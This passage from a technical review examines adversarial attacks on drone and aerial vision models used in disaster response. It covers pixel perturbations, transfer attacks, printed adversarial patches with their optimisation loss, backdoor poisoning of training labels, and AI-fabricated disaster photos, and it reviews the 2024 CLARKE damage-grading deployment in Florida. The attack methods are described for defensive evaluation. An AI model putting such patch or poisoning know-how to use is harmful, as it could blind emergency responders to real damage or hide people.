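which is close to the middle limit in the disaster experiment. A test with ordinary simulated fog, like the ones in the weather benchmarks, would miss this weakness completely.

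Zhuang and colleagues describe the fog as physically plausible, but they added it to image files. Nobody can control real fog over a town to within a few brightness levels, so the attacker still needs access to the file.

### Attacks without the network's weights

A black-box attacker can use a transfer attack, which means training a substitute network, altering an image to fool it, and hoping the same image fools the real model. An attacker who can submit images to the real model may also estimate its gradients from its outputs, but attackers have few chances to do this with an agency's internal model.

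Zhuang and colleagues prepared altered images on three networks and tested them on five others. Average success rates ranged from 34 to 52% across methods on a collection of 2,100 images, and from 54 to 84% on one of 30,800. The FogFool method had the highest rate on both, though the fog alone would have caused some of those errors.

The substitutes in this test were trained on the same images as the networks under attack, which is a large advantage. A real attacker could have this advantage against a model trained only on a public collection such as AIDERv2, because anyone can download the images. The attacker is less likely to have it against an agency that adds photographs from its own flights.

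Mei and colleagues found that changes computed on ResNet-50 also worked well against other sizes of ResNet, but that changes transferred poorly between convolutional networks and transformers. An attacker who doesn't know which network the target uses would probably start with ResNet-50 because it is so widely used. Kose and Zhou left black-box attacks to future work, so it is unknown how well their defence would work against them.

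Large vision-language models that interpret overhead images are also targets, and *GeoThreat* (2026) presents targeted transfer attacks on them. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore helps but is not a complete defence.

### Ensembles and detectors

An ensemble combines the outputs of several networks, so an attacker has to fool most of them at once. In *Adversarial Robust Aerial Image Recognition Based on Reactive-Proactive Defense Framework*, Lu, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried two ways to strengthen ensembles of three ResNet-18 networks, which they tested on images of land-use scenes and ships.

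One was adversarial training of each member. The other discouraged the members from sharing weaknesses. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of two networks' losses for the same image, then

g₁ · g₂ / (|g₁| |g₂|)

is 1 when a single change harms both networks equally and 0 when the directions that harm them are unrelated. Training penalised high values of this quantity and also large gradients.

The next table gives accuracy on 420 test images from the 21-class UCM collection under the basic iterative method, with a limit of 16/255 and 20 steps.

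| Ensemble | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| No defence | 4.76% |
| Adversarial training | 24.76% |
| Penalty on shared weaknesses | 31.43% |

The undefended score is exactly 1 in 21, the same as guessing, so this attack may not have been as strong as possible either. Even so, accuracy after adversarial training was only about 25%. In the disaster experiment, the defended network scored 78.8% under a very similar attack (a limit of 16/255, 20 steps and a slightly larger step size). The results aren't directly comparable, because Lu and colleagues had 21 classes and small networks without pretraining, and they trained against a limit of 8/255 but tested at 16/255. Still, the 54-point gap is another reason to doubt that 75% accuracy under attack is typical.

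Lu and colleagues also built a detector that rejects suspicious images before the ensemble classifies the rest. They tested it with transfer attacks on 2,000 clean and 2,000 attacked images. Against PGD, it judged 88.85% of the 4,000 correctly. That figure and the 115 attacked images that got through imply the following:

- All mistakes: 4,000 × 11.15% = 446
- Attacked images accepted: 115 of 2,000, or 6%
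- Clean images rejected: 446 − 115 = 331 of 2,000, or 17%

The ensemble then labelled 47 of the 115 accepted images correctly, so only 68 of the attacked images (3.4%) got a wrong label. But the detector discarded one clean image in six. On a 20-minute flight with one image per second and no attacker, it would discard about 200 clean images.

Rejecting an image may also help an attacker who wants to keep responders from learning about a fire, because a discarded image hides the fire as well as a mislabelled one. To prevent this, the system would have to pass rejected images to a person, who may not have time to review them. The system also takes about 0.1 seconds per image on desktop graphics cards and would run more slowly on a drone's computer.

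### Purification and compression

Purification is meant to remove an attacker's changes from an image before classification. The method in *Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models* adds random noise to mask those changes, then restores the image with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. Too little noise leaves the attack in place, and too much destroys details of the scene.

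On UCM, purification raised accuracy under two iterative attacks from near zero to between 53 and 76%, depending on the network. The same classifiers scored 91 to 96% on clean images, so many errors remained. The test also favoured the defence in two ways. The white-box attacks targeted only the classifier, whereas a well-informed attacker would plan for the purifier too. The method also used 100 attacked images to choose the amount of noise, and an emergency service would not have such images before its first attack.

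Purifying an image takes 10 to 120 passes through the diffusion model at the noise levels tested. That is feasible for processing a few suspicious images on the ground but hardly feasible for live video on a drone.

Ordinary JPEG compression takes much less computation and removes some attacks by discarding fine detail. In the tests by Zhuang and colleagues, compression at quality 50 cut the success rate of PGD on ResNet-50 from 100% to 21.6%, that of AutoAttack from 100% to 28.1% and that of FogFool from 96.6% to 30.1%. Another smoothing method cut PGD's success rate on DenseNet-121 to 23.8% but left FogFool's at 68.3%. The attacks were not adapted to the compression or smoothing, and an attacker who adapted them would probably succeed more often.

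*ARMOR* (2026) proposes a defensive training method for aerial object detectors when data are scarce, as they often are in disaster work. The *Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026) still describes reliable performance under attack as an open challenge. It calls for certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee covering every change to an image within a stated limit. Such a guarantee would avoid the main weakness of testing defences with known attacks, which is that a better attack may always turn up.

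### The access an attacker would need

White-box PGD on a real drone system requires the model's weights and a way to change the image before the model processes it. Anyone can get the weights if the developers have published them. For a private model, the attacker would need a leak, a break-in or help from an insider.

Where the attacker can change the image depends on how it travels:

- Live video crosses a radio link. Lu and colleagues assume that the attacker breaks into the Wi-Fi connection between the drone and its controller and alters images on the way. The attacker would have to do this in real time, and any compression afterwards could weaken the changes.
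- Mapping photographs stay on a memory card until landing, and the finished maps go into shared folders. Someone with a login to such a folder could alter a map at leisure. Altering the photographs before stitching would be harder, because the software warps and blends them. None of the experiments above includes this step.
- A model on the drone reads images straight from the camera, so there is no link to intercept. The attacker would have to take over the drone's own software.

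An attacker with any of this access also has simpler options, such as deleting an image, replacing it with an old one or editing the list of damaged buildings. An adversarial example is harder to notice because nothing seems missing or out of place. A person who looked at the altered picture would still see the fire, but responders cannot look at every picture.

In the published tests, therefore, the attacker is capable and has unusually good access. *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (2026), a survey of ways to detect attacks on drones, recommends testing realistic threats instead of theoretical extremes. For disaster models, that would mean testing transfer attacks on full-size photographs that then go through the agency's usual compression, stitching and resizing.

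Ordinary computer security may protect against pixel attacks better than any change to the vision model. If the drone cryptographically signs each image file when it takes the picture, the receiver can detect later changes to the file, however small. Software that stitches or compresses the images would have to check the signatures and then sign its own output. Signatures do not help if the attacker controls the drone or alters the scene in front of the camera.

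## Physical attacks and fabricated images

An attacker who cannot access the image files can still change the scene a drone photographs. Attackers usually do this by adding an adversarial patch, a printed pattern designed to mislead a model that processes an image of it.

PGD computes a separate change for each image and sets every pixel exactly. A printed patch has to work in every photograph the drone takes, at any height and angle and in any light or weather, even after the printer has shifted its colours and the camera has blurred its details. But the attacker can use any colours in a patch, whereas pixel attacks usually change each value by only a few brightness levels.

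### Designing a pattern for print

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, were among the first to test printed patches from above. They tried to hide cars from YOLOv3, a common object detector that they had retrained on overhead images of cars and whose weights they knew. The detector gives each box an objectness score from 0 to 1, which expresses its confidence that the box contains an object. Boxes that score below 0.5 usually don't count as detections. Starting from a random pattern P, software adjusted the colours to lower

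L(P) = max(S) + 0.01 · NPS(P) + 2.5 · TV(P).

- max(S) is the highest objectness score in the image.
- NPS, the non-printability score, adds up how far each pixel's colour is from the nearest colour a printer can produce.
- TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A low value means a smooth pattern, which loses less when the camera blurs it.

During this process, the software pasted the pattern onto cars in training photographs at random sizes, rotated it by up to 20 degrees, and varied its brightness, contrast and noise. A pattern that lowers the score under all these changes is more likely to work outdoors.

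The roof patch measured 1,189 by 841 millimetres. It would span about 32 by 22 pixels at 3.74 centimetres per pixel, the mean for CRASAR-U-DROIDs, but only about four by three in a satellite image at 30 centimetres per pixel. A dozen pixels leave little room for a pattern, so the experiment is much better evidence about drone images than about the satellite images Du and colleagues warn about.

### Printed patches on three cars

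The researchers filmed a side street from a tenth-floor balcony 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. Some cars had a patch on the roof, and others had three printed strips on the ground around them, which an attacker could place without touching the car. The table covers parked cars and gives the average objectness score with the patch or strips divided by the average without them.

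| Scene | Car | Light | Roof patch | Strips around the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side street | Grey | Sun | 0.251 | 0.429 |
| Side street | White | Sun | 0.285 | 0.748 |
| Side street | Grey | Shade | 0.255 | Not tested |
| Side street | White | Shade | 0.197 | Not tested |
| Car park | Grey | Sun | 0.509 | Not tested |
| Car park | White | Sun | 0.746 | Not tested |
| Car park | Blue | Shade | 0.208 | Not tested |

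The roof patches clearly worked on the side street, including on moving cars, where the ratios were 0.343 and 0.286. The drone results are less convincing. Unpatched cars in the car park scored above 0.9 in the published example, so a ratio of 0.746 would lower the white car's score to about 0.67, and the detector would still find it. The attack worked best on the blue car, but that was also the only car in the shade, so the test cannot separate the effect of colour from the effect of shade.

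Du and colleagues also did not test printed random patterns for comparison. When they pasted random patterns onto car park images digitally, scores fell by 51% on average. The printed patches lowered scores by 49% on the grey car and 25% on the white one, so covering part of the roof with any busy pattern might have lowered them as much.

### The 2026 study

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) returned to the same side street and type of detector. They compared a roof patch, three strips around the car and two strips beside it. They also made versions of each using training images with simulated snow, rain, fog, autumn colours or changes in brightness. The next table gives the digital results on test images without added weather. A stronger attack produces a lower mean average precision and a larger fall in score.

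| Placement | Pattern | Mean average precision | Average fall in objectness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 56.2% | – |
| Roof | Optimised | 6.0% | 72.6% |
| Roof | Optimised with weather | 4.1% | 53.8% |
| Roof | Random | 20.0% | 29.1% |
| Three strips | Optimised | 7.5% | 85.5% |
| Three strips | Optimised with weather | 4.9% | 79.4% |
| Three strips | Random | 27.3% | 20.7% |
| Two strips | Optimised | 10.9% | 67.4% |
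| Two strips | Optimised with weather | 5.5% | 66.5% |
| Two strips | Random | 39.7% | 15.7% |

Woo and Lee conclude that training with weather effects does not necessarily make a patch stronger. The fall in score supports this, but measured by mean average precision, the training made the patch stronger in all three placements, and again on test images with simulated weather. Mean average precision is closer to what a crew cares about, which is whether the detector finds the cars without reporting ones that aren't there.

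They also attribute the loss of precision mainly to the optimised patterns. But for the roof patch, a random pattern caused 36 of the 50 points lost, so a tarpaulin or a layer of debris might hide a car from this detector without any attacker.

The effect of the three strips depended heavily on how smooth their pattern was. With no weight on total variation, they lowered scores by 33%. A weight of 1 increased the reduction to 81%, but a weight of 40 smoothed the pattern so much that the reduction fell to 47%.

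The strips worked best in digital tests, but the roof patch worked best outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest that slight misplacement or a change of viewing angle makes the strips less effective, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. This is plausible, but the physical results in their paper are those of Du and colleagues, including the number of video frames, so the finding is still based on tests of two parked cars in sunlight.

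### Other detectors and other targets

An attacker rarely knows which detector an agency uses. Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas (2023), in *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection*, made a patch for the small version of YOLOv5 and pasted it onto cars in drone images. The patch hid 78% of the cars that the detector had found without the patch. On the large version of YOLOv5, it hid 69% or 79%, depending on how they had trained that version.

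The patch transferred well because the two networks are so similar. *ARMOR* describes a test on a less similar pair, in which a patch made for YOLOv3 lowered the average score of a retrained YOLOv3 from 0.96 to 0.36. The same patch lowered the average score of YOLOv11n, a much smaller and newer network, only from 0.66 to 0.55.

Adversarial patches can also hide people from detectors. In tests by Shrestha and colleagues, the small detector's average precision for people fell from 0.68 to 0.03 with adversarial patches and to 0.53 with random ones. But the tests excluded objects that filled less than 0.05% of the image. In a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, that cutoff would exclude anything smaller than about 77 by 77 pixels, and a hiker seen from search height may be only 13 pixels wide.

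A person looking at the picture would probably notice these garish patterns. *Environmental Matching Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection* (2024) proposes patches coloured to blend into the surroundings, which would make human checks less reliable.

### Defences against patches

One kind of defence finds the patch and covers it before the detector runs. *PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looks for regions that do not belong in the scene and whose image quality differs from their surroundings. It needs no extra training and works with any detector. It may work less well on disaster scenes, where boats in streets and tarpaulins on roofs also look out of place.

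*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences on ground-level images of people. Across 11 detectors, the best three defences raised average precision under attack from about 31% to 76 or 77%. The gains depended heavily on the detector, so an agency would have to test a defence with its own detector. NutNet, the best defence overall, raised Mask R-CNN's score from 29% to 87% but lowered YOLOv7's from 65% to 64%.

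Many of the defences failed against attackers who knew about them. PAD held up better than most, but it took about 30 seconds per image. In photographs of printed patches, it also tended to mistake people for patches and remove them, which would be a serious fault in a search for a missing person.

*ARMOR* tests PAD on aerial images of the side street that Du and colleagues filmed. In the published example, PAD found and covered only one of two patches, and the detector still missed the car whose patch was covered.

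The paper's own defence instead changes how the detector is trained. It first retrains the detector normally, then trains it on images with everything outside the labelled boxes blacked out and random patches on the cars, so that it learns to recognise a car despite a patch. A last round mixes the original backgrounds back in, because a detector trained only on blacked-out images reports many cars that aren't there. The table gives average confidence scores for real cars.

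| Test | Ordinary retraining | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| Street, no patch | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Street, patch made for the original detector | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Street, patch made for the retrained detector | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Drone over car park, no patch | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Drone over car park, patch made for the retrained detector | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Street, printed patch | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Motion blur, no patch | 0.95 | 0.65 |
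| Motion blur, printed patch | 0.23 | 0.59 |

This large improvement came from fewer than 1,000 training images and persisted after printing. A stronger attack still lowered the street score to 0.48, just below the usual threshold. The defence also has a drawback that the paper's summary omits. With motion blur and no attacker, confidence was 0.65 instead of 0.95, and a moving drone produces blur on every flight.

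The method might not suit damage models, because blacking out the surroundings would remove the floodwater that helps determine a building's grade.

*A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) compares a road vehicle's detections in successive video frames and looks for a patch if they are inconsistent. This defence would probably help less on a drone, because a car and the patch on its roof come into view together, so the detector may not have found the car in any earlier frame.

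*Adversarial Defense in Aerial Detection* (Chen and Chu, 2023) proposes combining ordinary cameras, infrared and radar, and asking a person to confirm likely targets. The idea is sensible because one printed pattern is unlikely to fool all three sensors. But the evidence is weak because Chen and Chu tested it in a war-game simulation and chose the detection rates themselves.

### Patches that steer a drone

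When an attack misleads a detector, the map has a gap or a wrong entry, but someone can still recheck the photograph. If a network steers the drone, an error changes the drone's course before anyone can check it. That changes what the camera films next, so one error can lead to another. The drone may leave its search area or hit somebody, and a crash may also destroy the photographs on its memory card.

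*Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues, 2023) proposes an attack on a network that helps a very small drone follow a person. The network estimates the person's position from each image, and the flight controller moves the drone to keep the person in view. In the attack, a second drone carries a pattern into the camera's view, which makes the network output a position that the attacker has chosen.

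The researchers knew the network's weights and pasted the patterns into stored images. This moved the estimates towards the chosen positions, but no drone flew in the test. Their claim that an attacker could gain full control of the other drone therefore goes beyond their results. They also describe earlier work by another team in which patches distorted a navigation system's estimate of the distance travelled, in simulation and in the real world.

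Drones that use their cameras to follow people or navigate are more exposed to physical attacks than drones on mapping flights like those after Hurricane Ian, because the mapping drones follow a pre-programmed route.

### Poisoned training images

An attacker can also tamper with the training data long before the flight, which is called data poisoning. A crude method is to add wrong labels, such as "no damage" on destroyed houses. A backdoor is harder to notice. To create one, the attacker adds a mark, such as a coloured square, to some training images and gives them all the same wrong label. The trained model then works normally except on images that contain the mark. Ordinary test images do not contain it, so a model with a backdoor can still get a high test score.

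An attacker could tamper with disaster datasets through their images or their labels. AIDER and DisasterEye include images from websites where anyone can post. In CRASAR-U-DROIDs, 55 volunteers labelled an average of about 364 buildings each, so a malicious volunteer could have mislabelled about 1.8% of the total. The review committee would probably have corrected much of this, but it changed 6.85% of the labels anyway, so the sabotage would have been hard to notice in the totals.

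Having two annotators independently label some of the same buildings would expose one person's repeated errors in one direction. It would also catch honest misunderstandings, which do the same damage to a model.

### Fabricated disaster pictures

AI-generated pictures can end up in image collections gathered from the web even when nobody planted them deliberately. A search for "flood" may now return scenes that never happened, and a model trained on them may learn visual patterns produced by the image generator. Such pictures can also mislead emergency staff directly.

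On the night of 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook north-west England. A picture on social media then appeared to show major damage to the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, stopped trains across the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it. The bridge was undamaged, but the stop delayed 32 services.

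PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* (2025) shows the picture, a night view of a brick viaduct with a partly collapsed wall. Two weeks later, nobody had verified the picture's source or opened a formal investigation, according to *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025) by the law firm CMS. The picture was not a drone image, and the accounts of the case mention no vision model.

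A minister told Parliament that Network Rail treated the picture like an unconfirmed call from the public (Parallel Parliament, *Railways*, 2025). It held trains while it checked CCTV, drivers' reports and structural sensors and sent staff to look. That was the right decision, since a 90-minute delay is much less harmful than a train on a broken bridge. But if hoaxes become common, staff may respond more slowly to a real picture.

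AI tools were unreliable at identifying such pictures at the time. Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train attack* (2025) describes two errors from November 2025. Users of the chatbot Grok got replies that a fabricated picture of a train attack appeared genuine, and Google Lens attributed the same picture to a BBC report. Newer tools may do better, but a picture's origin is more reliable evidence than its appearance. An agency that sends its own drone to the bridge knows who took the photograph, where and when.

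### Who might deceive an emergency drone

Researchers ran all the patch experiments described above, and none was an attack on a model that an emergency service was using. This is only weak evidence that such attacks do not happen, because a successful one could look like an ordinary missed detection. The table lists who might have a motive.

| Attacker | Aim | Likely method | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
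| Arsonist | Delay the response | A decoy fire elsewhere | Crews may have other reports of the real fire |
| Fraudulent claimant | A higher damage grade or payment | A tarpaulin over an intact roof, or a fabricated photograph | A visit by an inspector |
| Hostile state | Confusion and wasted resources | Altered maps, poisoned public data or many fake pictures | Access controls and checks against other sources |
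| Hoaxer | Attention | One AI-generated picture | A quick check by camera, staff or drone |

Attackers have easier methods than adversarial patches. An arsonist would struggle to hide a fire with one, because smoke soon spreads far beyond the area a printed patch could cover. Patches that hide people matter little in most searches, since lost hikers want to be found, but such patches could help someone hide from the police.

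A hostile state is the most capable of these attackers and could combine several methods, such as altering a damage map and posting fake pictures that match it. Checks against other sources work only if the attacker does not control those sources too.

Fraudulent claimants have a financial motive and can alter their own roofs without breaking in anywhere. They may not need to deceive a drone, because some remote inspections, like those in Alabama, rely on owners' photographs, which an owner can now fabricate in seconds. An agency should therefore send an inspector before it pays a large claim.

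## Damage assessment during Hurricanes Debby and Helene

The best-documented use of a drone damage model was in Florida in 2024, where a model graded buildings after Hurricanes Debby and Helene. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025) describe the work in *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use of a Machine Learning ...*. They believe it was the first time emergency managers used such a model's output on drone images during a response. The reported problems came from a shrunken image, misplaced building outlines, slow connections and awkward file formats, and none came from an attacker. Researchers have since counted one other drone system in operational use, after the 2024 floods in Valencia, Spain.

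Almost everything known about the model's use in Florida comes from the people who built it or flew the drones. Their paper covers what went wrong during the deployment and explicitly does not assess accuracy.

### Who flew and what they photographed

Florida State University's Center for Disaster Risk Policy flew the drones as part of FL-UAS1, a state task force, and a team at Texas A&M University ran the model. Local and state agencies chose the flight areas for their own purposes, so the researchers could use only the suitable imagery from those flights, which consisted of one map from Debby, a Category 1 hurricane, and two from Helene, a Category 4. Pennsylvania also sent images from a crewed aircraft.

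| Date in 2024 | Place | Aircraft | Ground sample distance | Data sent | Buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 August | Branford, Florida (Debby) | Drone | 4.51 cm | 14.10 GB | 222 |
| 16 August | Tioga County, Pennsylvania (remains of Debby) | Crewed | 9–11 cm | 456 GB | – |
| 27 September | Mayo, Florida (Helene) | Drone | 1.65 cm | 7.01 GB | about 147 |
| 28 September | Dekle Beach, Florida (Helene) | Drone | 25.3 cm | 0.015 GB | 46 |

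The figure for Mayo is the 193 buildings that the team reported for Helene minus the 46 building outlines in Dekle Beach. All the Florida buildings were in rural residential areas.

### How the buildings got their grades

The Branford team sent raw photographs, which still needed stitching, while the Helene teams sent finished orthomosaics. The researchers, who were not at the disaster sites, laid Microsoft's building outlines over each map. They then ran Attention UNet, the best of the eight models they had compared on unseen disasters, to rate every building on the Joint Damage Scale. Team members inspected all the output by hand before it went to emergency managers.

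In their later paper on the deployment, Manzini and colleagues report that the model assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes of computing. Managers probably received grades for no more than 369 of them, because the total appears to include 46 buildings from the shrunken map of Dekle Beach, whose grades the researchers withheld because they judged them invalid. The paper gives the volume of Helene imagery as 7.025 GB, which is exactly the combined size of that map and the Mayo map.

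The model assessed 415 buildings in eighteen minutes, or 2.6 seconds each. The volunteers who labelled the training images took a median of two seconds per outline, so one of them could have graded the same buildings in roughly a quarter of an hour, though with more mistakes than a reviewed set would have. At this scale the model saved little or no labour, particularly since people checked all its results afterwards. It would save far more on a map with thousands of buildings, but no one has yet used it on a map that large during a disaster in Florida.

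The manual inspection could catch an obvious mistake, such as "no damage" on a collapsed house, but not a flooded interior under a sound roof. Neither paper reports how many grades looked wrong during the inspection. That count would have been the easiest available estimate of the model's error rate, and future deployments could record it with almost no extra work.

### The Pennsylvania flight

Pennsylvania's emergency management agency asked the team to run the same model on images of flooding along the Tioga River. A local company had photographed the county in one flight, producing 436 map images with a total of 136.5 billion pixels, about 38 times as many pixels as the three Florida maps combined. The 415 buildings do not include any in these images. The flight took place about six weeks before Helene, although Texas A&M University's *Eyeing the damage of hurricane season* (2024) connects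 the Pennsylvania work with that storm.

The researchers attribute the model's poor results there to the mountains, but the images also came from a different kind of aircraft and camera, and some building outlines were out of place. In one published example from Tioga County, correcting the position of seven outlines changed six of the grades. Resolution is a less likely cause, because the images' resolution of 9 to 11 centimetres per pixel is within the range of the CRASAR-U-DROIDs maps, although near its coarse end.

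### The shrunken map of Dekle Beach

The team at Dekle Beach had only a weak wireless link, so it reduced its map to 15 MB before sending it. At five megabits per second, for example, that file would take 24 seconds to send, while the 7.01 GB map of Mayo would take more than three hours. A person could still see on the smaller map which houses had collapsed.

The shrunken map had too little detail for the model. Its ground sample distance was 25.3 centimetres, twice that of the coarsest map in CRASAR-U-DROIDs. A convolutional network learns patterns that span a certain number of pixels. A one-metre-wide hole in a roof spans about 27 pixels at the collection's mean resolution but only four in the shrunken map, where it may look more like a chimney or a stain.

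The researchers obtained the full-resolution map after the drone teams had gone home, and ran the model again. The two runs gave different labels to 38 of the 46 buildings (82.6%). Two runs that chose uniformly at random among the five labels would disagree on 80% on average.

As in the label audit, the disagreement does not show which labels are right. The two runs together made at least 38 mistakes, so at least one run made 19 or more. The run on the shrunken map probably made more of them, because that map was so far outside the training range. But nobody compared either run's grades with the actual houses, so the full-resolution grades may also contain many errors.

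The result also comes from one small community and one very large reduction in resolution. Even if the 46 buildings were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 69 to 91%. A field team deciding how far to shrink a file most needs to know how much harm a milder reduction would do, for example from 2 to 5 centimetres per pixel, and the result does not show this.

Manzini and colleagues conclude that models must handle a much wider range of resolutions than one would expect from drone cameras and flight heights. Tests on the original photographs cannot show whether a model does this, because the images change before they reach it.

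### Misplaced building outlines

The offset between the building outlines and a drone map varies across the map, so shifting all the outlines together does not correct it. At Dekle Beach, the researchers needed 13 separate adjustments to correct the 46 outlines. The average correction was 30.56 pixels, or between half a metre and 1.4 metres if the full-resolution map was about as detailed as the other two Florida maps.

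Running the model on the full-resolution map with the outlines before and after correction gave different labels for 18 of the 46 buildings (39.1%). A one-metre shift moves only about a tenth of a ten-metre-wide house's outline off its roof. If such a small shift changed so many grades, the pixel counts for competing grades were probably close on many of the buildings. People using a list with only one grade per house can't see these near ties.

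In the later paper, Manzini and colleagues restate this result as a loss of performance of "at least 39.1%". The data do not establish that. Let a be the model's accuracy with corrected outlines and b its accuracy with misplaced ones. If 18 of 46 labels differ, then

−18/46 ≤ a − b ≤ 18/46.

The true difference depends on what happened to those 18 labels when the outlines were out of place.

| Effect of the misplaced outlines on the 18 labels | Change in accuracy |
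|---|---|
| All 18 went from right to wrong | −39.1 points |
| 9 went from right to wrong and 9 from wrong to right | 0 |
| All 18 went from one wrong grade to another | 0 |
| All 18 went from wrong to right | +39.1 points |

So 39.1 points is the largest loss of accuracy compatible with the result. The last row is unlikely, because an outline that includes part of the lawn should not help the model. Some loss is therefore plausible, but its size is unknown.

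The researchers' own comparison of eight models is better evidence because it has labels to check the output against. Using the original outlines instead of corrected ones lowered the best model's macro F1 by only 0.019, or about 4%, and no other model lost more. Misplaced outlines seem to have done much less harm there than the later paper suggests, although the outlines at Dekle Beach may have been unusually bad. An average over four disasters can also hide a single map with badly wrong grades.

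Correcting outlines by hand takes time that a response team may not have. The team can delay the grades to fix the outlines, or send the grades sooner with more risk of error. There is too little evidence so far to tell which is better.

### A day's wait for the data

In every case, the researchers got the images about a day after hearing that a flight had taken place. In Florida, the drone teams relied on Starlink satellite links and FirstNet, a mobile network for US emergency services, and their other duties took priority over sending files. Pennsylvania's images were already online, but the researchers had to download all 456 GB through a web browser.

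Even if the model had computed the grades instantly, managers would have received them only 18 minutes sooner. The deployment therefore did not demonstrate the gain of at least a day that the researchers expect from such models.

During Helene, someone carried one orthomosaic to the emergency managers by hand, and the researchers could not run the model on it until the field teams had left. They do not say which map it was. If it was the map of Mayo, the managers had no usable grades from either Helene map during the field operation, because the researchers had withheld the Dekle Beach grades.

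Running the model next to the drone team would avoid the upload. Manzini and Gottron report that the system can now run offline on a standard laptop, and its developers say that a gaming laptop can process a map of 2,000 houses in about seven minutes. But someone in the field would also have to recognise bad output, and in 2024 the people who could do that were the researchers, who worked remotely.

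### Map files that few people could use

For Debby, the researchers delivered GeoJSON and KML files, which store locations and labels for use in mapping software. They also sent a map with coloured outlines, bar charts of the damage counts and the model's confidence scores. They had assumed that emergency managers would prefer map files, but few people in the response had the software or training to use them. The drone operation had access to one mapping specialist at an emergency operations centre, who soon had too much work.

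On the managers' advice, the team added spreadsheets and PDF files that list each building's grade and street address. In *Inside the Drone-Powered 'Magic Box' for Emergency Management* (Magill, 2025), project leader Robin Murphy says that some agencies want only the spreadsheet and others only the map overlays.

This was the easiest of the four problems to solve, but the solution hides misplaced outlines. On a map, a manager can see that an outline lies half on a road and distrust its grade, but a spreadsheet row contains only an address and a grade. Linking each row to a small picture of the building with its outline would let managers still check the placement.

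### What practitioners wanted to know

DroneXL's *AI Drone Tech CLARKE Maps Disaster Damage* (2025) reports that the team held a tabletop exercise with Florida officials in April 2025 and its first formal training in June. The training reached 91 practitioners from 57 agencies. It covered the limits of aerial images, which way the model tends to err, and how to plan flights and request the system.

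Of the 91 people who attended the training, 21 answered a survey asking whether they expected to use the system in the 2025 hurricane season. Nine said yes, 11 said maybe and one said no. The nine were 43% of respondents, but the share among all attendees could be anywhere from 10% to 87%, depending on what the other 70 thought. People who liked the training were probably more likely to respond, and the survey measured expected rather than actual use.

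Practitioners asked only one question about how well the model had performed in evaluation. They mostly asked whether its output would fit their existing procedures. This surprised Manzini and colleagues, who infer that accuracy scores do not reflect what practitioners care about, which is making faster and better decisions, so they call for new measures of success.

Another possible explanation is that the training had already discussed the model's errors, so some people had nothing left to ask. Others may have assumed that a system from a university, offered through a state task force, had already passed the necessary tests. Managers usually have little contact with the person who runs the model, so a mistaken belief about its accuracy could persist for a long time. Asking practitioners how many of 100 grades they expect to be right would be a simple way to check for such beliefs.

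Accuracy also matters more for some uses than others. Murphy describes two phases. In the first 72 hours, responders want to know which neighbourhoods are worst hit and how to reach them. Later, agencies want counts of damaged buildings and roads for state and federal reimbursement claims. A wrong damage grade in the first phase may send a crew to the wrong street for an hour, but the crew will see the mistake on arrival. In the second phase, a wrong grade can end up in an official claim without anyone visiting the house.

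### CLARKE in late 2026

The system is now called CLARKE, for Computer vision and Learning for Analysis of Roads and Key Edifices. Its developers held a second course in September 2025, a two-hour online class with a written test. Texas A&M University said that it and FL-UAS1 would install and run the software, and that the course would teach emergency managers about the system's limitations and blind spots. The university also said the course would explain how the damage labels correspond to FEMA's standards, but no published comparison with FEMA's inspections yet supports such a conversion.

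Manzini told Magill that month that CLARKE was in "early beta" and that his team wanted to take part in any deployment to make sure the model worked properly. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment from the CURSE'26 Exercise* (Manzini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes the May 2026 exercise, in which CLARKE was part of the standard procedure for 23 drone teams. A data manager from the research group still ran the model and reviewed the results.

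The exercise allows a rough comparison with the delays of 2024. Computing took an average of 3.5 minutes per map, for buildings and roads together, and uploading took an estimated hour or so, even though the wireless networks were intact. Florida State University had planned to measure the time from the end of a flight to the arrival of its data, but the researchers report that nobody recorded specific upload times.

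CLARKE's building model has also changed since 2024. It now uses a transformer, ScaleMAE, with an output stage called UperNet. In the eight-model comparison, that combination scored 0.382 on unseen disasters, well below the 0.511 of the model used during Debby and Helene. The current version may be much better, but the exercise included almost no damage to grade, so its results can't confirm that. The experience from 2024 is therefore better evidence about the workflow than about the model Florida would use today.

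By late November 2026, 125 responders from 63 agencies in 14 states and Puerto Rico had trained on CLARKE, according to Texas A&M University's *Texas A&M disaster-response AI gains national recognition, expanded use among emergency responders* (2026). Some came from federal agencies, including NASA. In the same article, Manzini says that CLARKE delivers assessments "in minutes instead of 18 to 24 hours". That figure refers to computing time, so managers will benefit from the speed only if the images reach the computer quickly.

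The university also promotes CLARKE as a way to plan routes around damaged roads. But a month earlier, Manzini and colleagues had concluded that the road model was not ready for operational use, after its output showed about seven times as much damaged road as there really was. A route planner using this output could send an ambulance on a long detour around an open road. Until the road model improves, agencies should treat the two parts of CLARKE as separate products.

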